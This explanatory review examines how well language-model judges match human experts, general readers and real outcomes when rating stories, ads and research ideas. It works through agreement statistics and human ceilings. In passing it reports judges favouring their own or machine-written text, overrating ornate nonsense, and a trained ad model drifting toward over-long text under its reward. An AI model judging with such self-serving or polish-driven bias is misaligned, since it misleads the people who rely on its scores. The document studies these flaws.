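# How reliable are language models as judges of creative and persuasive work?

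## What a model judge does and what it is checked against

A model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, asked to score a piece of work or pick the better of two. Researchers mostly call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong models matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. Model judges have since been used on stories, advertisements, arguments and research ideas. Such work has no answer key, and qualified human judges are slow and expensive, so a verdict in seconds is attractive. How much that verdict is worth depends heavily on what it is compared with.

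### From prompt to verdict

The prompt for a model judge contains an instruction, the criteria, the work itself and a format for the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical example. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks it to rate a response from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It then gives the question and the response, and ends by asking for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number. The model replies in ordinary text, and a short script extracts the number.

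The criteria determine what a judge's score means. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertisements placed inside chatbot answers, people compare two versions on six questions: which reads more smoothly, which ad is easier to notice, which leaves the rest of the answer more useful, which ad they would sooner click, which feels less manipulative, and which they prefer overall. An ad can be easier to notice but feel more manipulative, so a prompt to pick only "the better ad" doesn't specify how much each criterion should count.

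Scoring formats also differ. With a single score, the judge reads one piece and returns one number. A rubric adds detail, and Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Some rubrics describe what each score looks like, so that scoring becomes a multiple-choice question. Others list several criteria and give only a range for each. The story collection HANNA, for instance, has ratings for coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, relevance and complexity.

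In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two pieces, labelled A and B, and names the better one. Careful users run each pair in both orders because many judges favour a piece because of where it appears in the prompt (position bias). Comparisons often distinguish pieces of similar quality better than scores do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys assessed answers at several levels of quality. Their pairwise judgments recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A GPT-5.4 grader also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared pairs. On US law exams, however, a pairwise judge given the rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading.

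A panel collects several verdicts and takes the majority or the average. The verdicts can come from different models or from one model run many times. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did.

### Off-the-shelf and trained judges

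The kinds of judging described so far need only a prompt. An off-the-shelf judge is a general model used this way, with no training on human choices for the task. Its standard comes from the prompt and from whatever it learned about good writing or good advertising in its general training.

A trained judge is a model that its makers have fitted to records of what people preferred or did. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, built one at Meta. Facebook advertisers were already trying out several texts for the same ad while the image, title and target audience stayed fixed. Jiang and colleagues paired those texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. They then fitted a model that gives each text a score $r$, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference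 in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the scores until texts that drew more clicks tend to score higher. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that method ordered similar texts less accurately.

Judges of either type have two main uses. In an evaluation, their scores rank AI systems or the stories and ads those systems produce. In training, a judge supplies the reward. The model being trained writes an ad, the judge scores it, and an algorithm shifts the model towards text that scores higher. A trained judge in this role is called a reward model. Jiang and colleagues used theirs to train AdLlama, an ad-writing model. They added a penalty for drifting far from the starting model and another for length, since the model tended to write ads that were too long. In a ten-week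 live test with about 35,000 advertisers, those given AdLlama got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those given a model trained to imitate curated ads. Off-the-shelf judges can supply rewards too, and Xu and colleagues mention rubric scores as a training signal.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers check a model judge's verdicts against expert judgment (what people with professional skill in the field think), audience preference (what ordinary readers or viewers say they like) or a behavioural outcome (what an audience did, such as clicking, buying or changing an opinion). These three measures often disagree.

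Experts and general readers can disagree about which piece of fiction is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from top US creative writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt alone, 28 readers with the same professional training as the writers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. Among 516 college-educated general readers the figure was 1.82, so they preferred the AI writing. A model judge that favoured those AI excerpts would therefore score well if checked against the general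 readers and badly if checked against the experts. After a model was trained further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI text, with figures of 1.87 for the experts and 5.42 for the general readers.

Earlier studies loosely fit the same pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tabulates several of them. Average readers favored AI writing over human writing, while literary experts favored the human writing. The studies also compared AI with different human writers, so the type of reader may not explain the whole difference.

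Professional designers can prefer ad banners that get fewer clicks. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025) asked 12 professional designers to rank three sets of three banners that had already run online, once by personal preference and once by expected click rate. Only 3 of the 36 predicted rankings matched the real order, while random guessing would have produced about 6 matches. The designers' own preferences ran against the real order in 23 of 36 cases. Three sets of banners are thin evidence about designers in general, and all three correct predictions concerned the same set.

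A larger campaign deliberately separated visual appeal from ad performance. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a release about a study by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, gives average click-through rates of 0.65% for a professional designer's images, 0.78% for AI images tuned for aesthetics alone, and 0.98% for images from a system that also learned from field tests.

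People's answers about whether they would click on an ad may differ from what they do, and a model's answer may differ from both. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, collected ads from teams of two humans and from teams of one human and one AI, then had people and an AI rate them. The AI rated the mixed teams' ads as more likely to attract clicks. Human raters saw no difference in click likelihood, and a field test on the social network X with about 4.9 million ad views found none either. Ju and Aral call the AI's rating unsurprising because the AI partner in those teams was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which hints at self-preference. Liking and effect can also differ for arguments. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* summarises earlier research as showing that people often think well of messages that persuade, but that raising their opinion of a message does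 not necessarily change their attitude.

A research idea can't be judged by counting clicks, so the nearest thing to an outcome is what happens when somebody carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI, and each spent roughly 100 hours turning it into a short paper. Before the ideas were carried out, expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Once reviewers saw the results, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant, but with only 43 ideas, the final human lead is not. Experts gave the scores both times, so the difference between the two rounds was the evidence they had.

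### Measuring agreement

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that agree with the label, such as an expert's choice or the ad with more clicks. It is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. For example, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compute accuracy only on comparisons where people did not call a tie. Their best judge reaches 85% by this measure on the MT-Bench set of chatbot answers.

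Rank correlation compares two orderings. Spearman's version, for $n$ items, is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. It runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the exact reverse). One of the designers in the study by Iwai and colleagues predicted A, B, C for a set whose real order was C, B, A. The rank differences are −2, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 8, and $r_s = 1 - 48/24 = -1$.

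Correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scores every story two points lower than the experts do still has a perfect rank correlation with them. This doesn't matter when the scores are used only to rank systems, but if there is a pass mark, the judge could fail stories that the experts would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, therefore reports the average size of the error alongside the correlations and checks pass-or-fail decisions separately.

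For decisions of that kind the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which asks how much better the agreement is than chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the labels were unrelated but each kept its own proportion of each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level, and negative for below chance.

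A/B tests of web pages show why the correction for chance matters. In an A/B test, a site randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a page and measures which version does better. If the new version won 94% of the tests in a collection, a judge that always picks the new version would be right 94% of the time. Expected agreement is the chance that the judge and the test both favor the new version plus the chance that both favor the old one, or 1.00 × 0.94 + 0 × 0.06 = 0.94. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94) = 0.

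The 94% comes from a real study, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), which tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Flash could pick A/B-test winners from screenshots. On one held-out batch, the model's repeated votes were unanimous for 33 tests, and the new version had won 31 of those (94%). The model was right on 25 of the 33. It chose the old version six times, wrongly each time, and chose the new version in both tests that the old one had won.

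| Judge | Tests the new version won | Accuracy | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the new version | 94% | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| Dooskin's judge, unanimous calls | 94% | 76% | 78% | −0.10 |
| Invented judge, lopsided tests | 94% | 95% | 90% | 0.52 |
| Invented judge, balanced tests | 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |

The invented judge in the lower rows shows that kappa can fall even when accuracy stays the same. On the lopsided set, it correctly identifies 92 of 94 new-version wins and 3 of 6 old-version wins. It is 95% accurate on both sets, but its kappa drops from 0.90 to 0.52 when one answer dominates. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected measures.

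Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but is more general. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and can treat a 7 against an 8 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9.

These measures also apply to people. In the story experiment, the trained writers agreed with one another on quality at a kappa of 0.41, and the general readers at only 0.08. The general readers leaned clearly towards the AI text overall but hardly agreed on individual pairs. This low agreement limits how well any judge could match their individual choices, a limit called the human ceiling.

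### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same question twice, and valid if the answer is right. Consistency is easy to test because it requires no human labels. It also depends partly on the model's settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time with the model's randomness turned off, and as little as 70% of the time with it turned up.

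High consistency is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that always chose whichever piece came first would be perfectly consistent if it saw the same pair in the same order each time. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a repeat reliability of 0.992. But on JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct, its kappa was 0.289, third lowest of 21.

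Dooskin's screenshot judge was consistent but predicted live outcomes poorly. Its unanimous calls matched those of an earlier, independent run on all 31 tests the two runs shared, but those tests came from the batch on which its kappa was −0.10. Adding votes did not help much. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88 but with the real winners at only about 0.2, and Dooskin estimates that 16 votes gave about as much information as two independent ones.

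Human panels can have the same defect. Fifteen experts who took Dooskin's test agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53, but their agreement with the outcomes was roughly 0. By the standard formula, $n$ votes with average correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent votes. Treating 0.53 as the correlation gives 15 / 8.42, or about 1.8 independent experts. DeShong and colleagues use agreement between judges only to decide which judges deserve an expert's time, because judges with a shared bias can agree and still be wrong.

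The labels need checking too. Dooskin recalculated the statistics behind 336 recorded A/B-test winners and found that 148 came from tests without a statistically significant result. The judge's kappa was 0.141 against all the labels and 0.108 against only the significant ones. Dropping the other labels should have raised kappa if they were just noisy. Dooskin's explanation is that the catalogue's compilers and the model had learned the same folk wisdom about web design, so their choices of winner matched on close tests. However, the uncertainty ranges around the two kappas overlap widely, and Dooskin calls the finding exploratory.

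## The view that model judges match people well enough

People who judge creative work often disagree, as even the trained writers did in the story experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. If two qualified readers reach different verdicts on the same pair of stories, no judge can agree with both. Defenders of model judges therefore argue that a model only needs to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They consider a model that meets this standard as good as one more human rater, and far cheaper.

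Some researchers now treat it as settled that model judges match people well enough. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of AI-written science fiction, used GPT-4o to score stories on five aspects, including character depth and world-building. It justified this choice by citing earlier work in which models got results "comparable to human evaluators, even on creativity tasks".

### The 2023 result

Much of the confidence in model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including maths, coding, writing and roleplay. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. When both judges picked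 a winner, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's reasoning when their votes differed from the model's. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

The 85% agreement figure excludes ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time (guessing among three options would give 33%). Agreement also ranged from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones, so the average depends on which chatbots were tested.

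*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The model and the users picked the same winner 2,298 times and opposite winners 1,102 times. That is 68% agreement, down from the 87% GPT-4 reached on Arena votes in 2023. The drop doesn't mean GPT-4.1 is a worse judge, because the two methods treated close cases differently. GPT-4.1 saw each pair in only one order and called a tie on about 4% of the queries, so it named a winner in many close cases that the 2023 method would have set aside.

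### Working out the human ceiling

Suppose that for every pair of stories there is a consensus choice, the one most qualified readers would make. Each reader picks it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Two readers agree when both pick it or both miss it:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A single reader makes the consensus choice 80% of the time, so even a perfect judge, which always makes that choice, agrees with that reader only 80% of the time. Another human would agree with that reader 68% of the time.

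Now take a judge that agrees with individual readers 73% of the time. If it makes the consensus choice with probability $q$, then

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.73$$

and $q$ is about 0.88. A judge that seems to be wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs actually misses the consensus on about 12% of them, while a typical reader misses it on 20%. This is the best argument for the view, and it is a good one: raw agreement with single human labels makes a judge look worse than it is.

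But 73% is a poor score if people agree with each other more often. Suppose two readers agree 81% of the time, as on MT-Bench. By the same arithmetic, each reader makes the consensus choice about 89% of the time, so the ceiling is 89%. A judge scoring 73% then makes the consensus choice on only 79% of pairs, less often than a typical reader does.

Zheng and colleagues estimated the MT-Bench ceiling directly by checking how often individuals agreed with the human majority. Without ties, the ceiling was 90% to 91%, close to the calculated figure and a little above GPT-4's 85%. With ties, it was 81% to 83%, well above GPT-4's 66%. Both ceilings are somewhat high because each person's own vote counted toward the majority.

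Researchers do cite scores in this range as evidence that a judge works. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used two model judges on research proposals. The judges agreed with human annotators about 77% of the time on likely citation impact and about 72% on originality, which the paper calls consistent with the MT-Bench study. But the MT-Bench figure that also leaves out ties is 85%. Whether 72% is good also depends on how often people agree with each other about the originality of such proposals.

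The rate at which two readers agree doesn't determine the highest agreement a judge could reach with readers, because some pairs are harder than others. If readers split 80/20 on every pair, two readers agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a reader 80% of the time. If readers are unanimous on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the other 64%, two readers still agree 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the time, but the maximum for a judge falls to 68%, because either choice on an evenly split pair matches only half the readers. Estimating the maximum therefore takes several human votes on each pair.

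### Newer tests on creative work

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) report the closest match between a model judge and people on fiction. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, they trained models to write more varied stories, using the small open model Gemma 3 12B as a judge, and checked its labels by hand on 100 stories. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%).

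Four of the labels were basic checks of whether the story followed the prompt, was complete, was coherent and was free of remarks such as "Here is your story". The other three were genre, tone and style. None of the seven labels rated the story's quality. The judge did slightly worse than people on the basic checks (93.2% against 96.7%) and about as well on genre, tone and style (85.4% against 84.8%). The human annotators agreed with each other on every story's completeness, so the judge's 94.1% on that label means it was wrong about roughly six stories in a hundred.

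*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of work that 162 people produced with a chatbot. Each person worked on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a persuasive message to an employer, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task. Three human raters scored 54 submissions per task on the same criteria without seeing GPT-5's scores.

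The raters agreed only weakly with each other, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.39 for images, 0.28 for messages and 0.23 for acronyms. GPT-5's correlation with the raters' average score was 0.58 for images, 0.17 for messages and 0.16 for acronyms. Both sets of correlations average 0.30 across the tasks, and Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They call human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer" on such subjective criteria, although GPT-5 was well above that level on images.

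*Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026) added ChatGPT 5.2 to a panel of four human judges with creative or research experience: two master's students, a postdoctoral researcher and a professional artist. The panel scored 30 works by professionals in creative industries. These were ten drawings that had to include certain shapes, ten stories that had to include certain words, and ten inventive ways of getting from the number 27 to 6. All the judges gave scores from 1 to 10 and had no definition of creativity. The humans earned €0.50 per work, and ChatGPT scored every work in 20 separate sessions.

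Addis and colleagues measured the panel's consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as judges agree more. For all 30 works, four human judges had an alpha of 0.78. Replacing one of them with ChatGPT gave between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on which human it replaced. For the stories, the all-human alpha was 0.63, and replacing one judge gave between about 0.49 and 0.76. ChatGPT's scores were also higher on average and less spread out than the humans', which would matter if there were a pass mark.

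### Comparing like with like

GPT-5 could beat the supposed ceiling on images because the ceiling is a correlation between two individuals, while GPT-5 was compared with an average of three people. An average can be much easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of scoring learners' spoken language, 80 trained raters had an average correlation of 0.39 with each other but 0.57 to 0.62 with the panel's average.

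A fairer question is how well one more human would match the same average. If two raters have a correlation of $r$, a further rater of the same kind should have the following correlation with the average of $k$ raters:

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

For the 80 speech raters, this gives 0.62, which is at the top of the observed range. Dividing the result by $\sqrt{r}$ gives the ceiling for an ideal judge with no random error. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also distinguishes matching a typical rater from matching an ideal one.

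The table applies both formulas to the two creative studies. The "one more human" and "ideal judge" columns are calculated. The human pair correlations for the panel with ChatGPT are also calculated, from that panel's alpha values.

| Study | Work | Two humans | One more human against the average | Model judge against the average | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Images | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
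| Morabito and colleagues | Messages | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Addis and colleagues | Drawings | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Addis and colleagues | Number puzzles | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Addis and colleagues | Stories | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

In this comparison, ChatGPT did at least as well as a fifth human on all three of its tasks, and GPT-5 did better than a fourth human on images. On messages and acronyms, GPT-5 scored less than half of what another human would be expected to score. The overall tie at 0.30 therefore combines a good result on images with bad results on persuasive and humorous writing.

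These samples are small. With 54 messages, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.4, a range that just includes the human figure. The results for ChatGPT are even less certain because there were only ten works per task. Other evidence on fiction is less favourable. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found only weak rank correlations between a model judge and people on human-written stories.

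A larger test on images supports the view. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images. The model judge's correlation with their average was 0.70, while each person's correlation with the average of the other three ranged from 0.59 to 0.66. Comparing the judge with the average of four people instead of three raises its correlation by only about 0.02. The paper concludes that a fifth human would be no more reliable than the judge.

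### The same average with different mistakes

A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be wrong about one whole kind of writing. In the earlier example, each reader makes the consensus choice 80% of the time. A judge could make that choice on every pair except the fifth that involve experimental fiction, and get all of those wrong. It would still agree with individual readers 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, as often as another reader does.

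Because the readers' misses are scattered, a majority of five readers makes the consensus choice on 94% of pairs, but five votes from the judge are still wrong on all the experimental fiction. If someone used this judge to rank writers or train a model, experimental work would lose every time.

In the panel with ChatGPT, the human judges gave one story an average of 7 out of 10, which tied it for second place among the ten. ChatGPT gave it a 4 in all 20 sessions, its second-lowest score. In the number task, ChatGPT gave an average of 7.55, its third-highest, to the entry that the humans placed last with an average of 2. These two cases show that repeating the question doesn't remove this kind of disagreement, but they are too few to show what sort of creativity ChatGPT undervalues or overvalues.

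Morabito and colleagues compared how closely GPT-5's scores matched the human average on two kinds of text. The correlation was 0.48 for work that people had made with Claude models, but only 0.18 for work made with GPT models. Judging from the reported significance levels, each group had about 27 cases, so the gap could be due to chance.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond correlation* that overall agreement hides a model's errors on clear-cut items by mixing them with contested ones. In one of their tests, Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Five people had labelled each pair. Over the whole set, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the model and the human majority, so the model looked like a good replacement. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed,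 the model scored 0.83, while a perfect replacement would have scored 1.00. The model disagreed with all five people on 11% of those pairs.

The sentence task has clearer answers than a story contest, and the model is old, but Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in the MT-Bench votes. They recommend reporting results separately for items people agree on and items they don't. Contested items are little help in assessing a judge, because when two people choose opposite sides, even a random choice matches one of them.

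The items where people agree are the most informative, and the scoring format can matter a lot on these items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each chatbot reply, and all of them agreed on about a quarter of the replies. On those replies, a model judge matched the people 93% of the time with yes-or-no labels, but only 63% of the time with a rating scale.

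### Testing a replacement directly

Some researchers have formally tested whether a model is as good a rater as another human. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced one such test and found that models can sometimes replace human raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended it to cases where different people rated different items. The extended test repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating and measures how the panel's agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

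Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 47%. The results depended mainly on the task, so a judge's success on one kind of work is weak evidence that it can be trusted on another. About 100 items were often enough to determine whether a model passed, which makes the test practical for most projects.

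A model can pass the test and still disagree with a smaller group within the pool, because the test compares it with a typical member of the whole pool. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when that matters. They also advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that people share too little judgment for a model to preserve. Agreement among the general readers in the story experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues was well below 0.2.

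## The view that model judges reward polish over quality

Some critics think that model judges systematically reward prose that is fluent, detailed and familiar in style, and miss surprise, meaning and craft. Most of the evidence for this view comes from stories and literary prose.

### Two hundred short stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi combined 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing their source. The model judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, scored one quality at a time so that a high mark for fluency would not raise the mark for originality. The table gives the average scores for five of the qualities.

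| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the two sets about equally. Only authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail) showed statistically significant differences, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge put the AI stories ahead on all eleven qualities. It gave every AI story 5.00 for creativity, originality, fluency, elaboration, effectiveness and value, so those scores could not distinguish the five models. Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference for AI stories self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so machine-text preference is the better name.

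The human stories got slightly more varied scores, so the judge's ranking of them could be compared with people's. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's, compares how often two raters put pairs of stories in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. Between the judge and people, it was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

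The judge also rated creativity differently from the readers. People's creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores. It tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose wording it could predict more easily. Human readers also slightly preferred predictable wording, but mainly when they rated effectiveness and elaboration.

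The correlation of 0.23 for creativity is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems. The judge gave the 100 human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5, so about nine in ten must have had full marks. Even if the other ten all got a 4 and were exactly the ten that people liked least, Kendall's correlation would be only about 0.43. The human scores were also noisy, with about 2.2 ratings per story. If these readers agreed with each other as weakly as the story judges in the study by Addis and colleagues, the formula for one more human gives a correlation of 0.37, or roughly 0.24 on Kendall's scale. The judge may therefore have ranked the stories for creativity about as well as another reader would have.

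That defence doesn't work for novelty or surprise. The judge's novelty scores varied far more from story to story, but didn't correlate significantly with people's. For surprise, the correlation was practically zero.

The judge's preference for the AI stories is harder to dismiss, although the comparison has weaknesses. The human writers were amateurs who answered different prompts from the models. The stories were available in English and Italian, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Many may therefore have read the human stories in Gemini 3 Pro's Italian translation, which could have smoothed over clumsy writing in the originals. The preference also comes from a single judge, Llama 3.3, which is well behind the best models of 2026.

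### Experts side with human writers, models with general readers

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a wider range of writers. They had 60 people and 60 models write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, the general readers were 96 people recruited online, and the model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. All three groups rated the stories' creativity out of 5 and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one.

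| Raters | Human stories | AI stories | Correct guesses about the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| General readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The model judges favoured the AI stories even more strongly than the general readers did. Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features of the stories that went with high scores. Experts' scores rose most clearly with how much a story differed in meaning from the others written around the same words. General readers and models tended to score such stories lower, and to score stories with more distinct words higher. The AI stories were wordier and much more alike than the human ones. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. General readers said they spotted AI writing by its wordiness and pointless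 adjectives, but they still rated the AI stories higher.

This fits the critics' account closely, but the analysis pools human and AI stories without controlling for who wrote them. A judge that preferred the AI stories for some unrelated reason would also seem to reward long stories and punish unusual ones. The experts may also have been biased by authorship, since they nearly always recognised the AI stories and may have marked them down for that reason. The expert panel was small, with only two students, and the models that wrote the stories date from 2024 or earlier.

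A judge that prefers an AI story to a human one may be right by expert standards. In the story experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts preferred the AI text after a model was trained on an author's complete works. Studies that use human authorship as a measure of quality would count those preferences as mistakes.

### Good phrases and bad ones

An overall score doesn't show what a judge is responding to. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined single phrases. They recruited 26 professional writers to read 50 passages from *New Yorker* stories and 50 by OLMo models, open models whose training text is public. Three writers judged whether each selected phrase made sense by itself, fitted the passage and was new. A phrase counted as creative only if it passed all three tests.

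Unusual wording was a poor guide to creativity. Among the quarter of phrases with the rarest word sequences, about 91% struck none of the writers as creative. In a small follow-up with newer models, GPT-5 produced "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is rare but did not fit its passage. One writer praised the human-written line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of ordinary word sequences.

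Saakyan and colleagues then gave the passages to GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to pick out the phrases that the writers had found new and, separately, the ones that didn't fit. The F1 score combines the share of a model's picks that were right with the share of the writers' phrases that it found, and runs from 0 to 100. The models scored above 40 on new phrases but below 20 on ill-fitting ones. Random picks would have been right less than 1% of the time, so even the lower scores show some skill.

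The writers often disagreed with each other. Their 7,542 judgments imply that at least two thirds of the phrases marked as ill-fitting were marked by only one of the three readers, and the same is true of the new phrases. This disagreement helps explain why all the scores are low, but not why bad phrases were so much harder to find than good ones.

A judge that notices striking phrases but overlooks the ones that don't belong should overrate ornate nonsense. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's GPT models for this. He began with a few plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain, wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, and asked the models to rate each one's literary quality out of 10, according to The News. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on, as The Star reported in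 *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). Because all the versions came from the same text, the test isolates style much better than comparing human stories with AI ones, but it covers only one company's models.

The phrase study also contains good evidence against this view. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count new phrases in a separate set of passages, in which trained writers and models had imitated famous authors. Three expert writers had already compared the passages and chosen the ones they preferred. The experts were more likely to have chosen a passage if GPT-5 found more new phrases in it than in its rival, but GPT-5's counts of ill-fitting phrases did not predict their choices. A strong model can therefore identify some of what experts value, at least when it is asked to find specific phrases rather than give an overall score.

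### Originality is easier to judge than appeal

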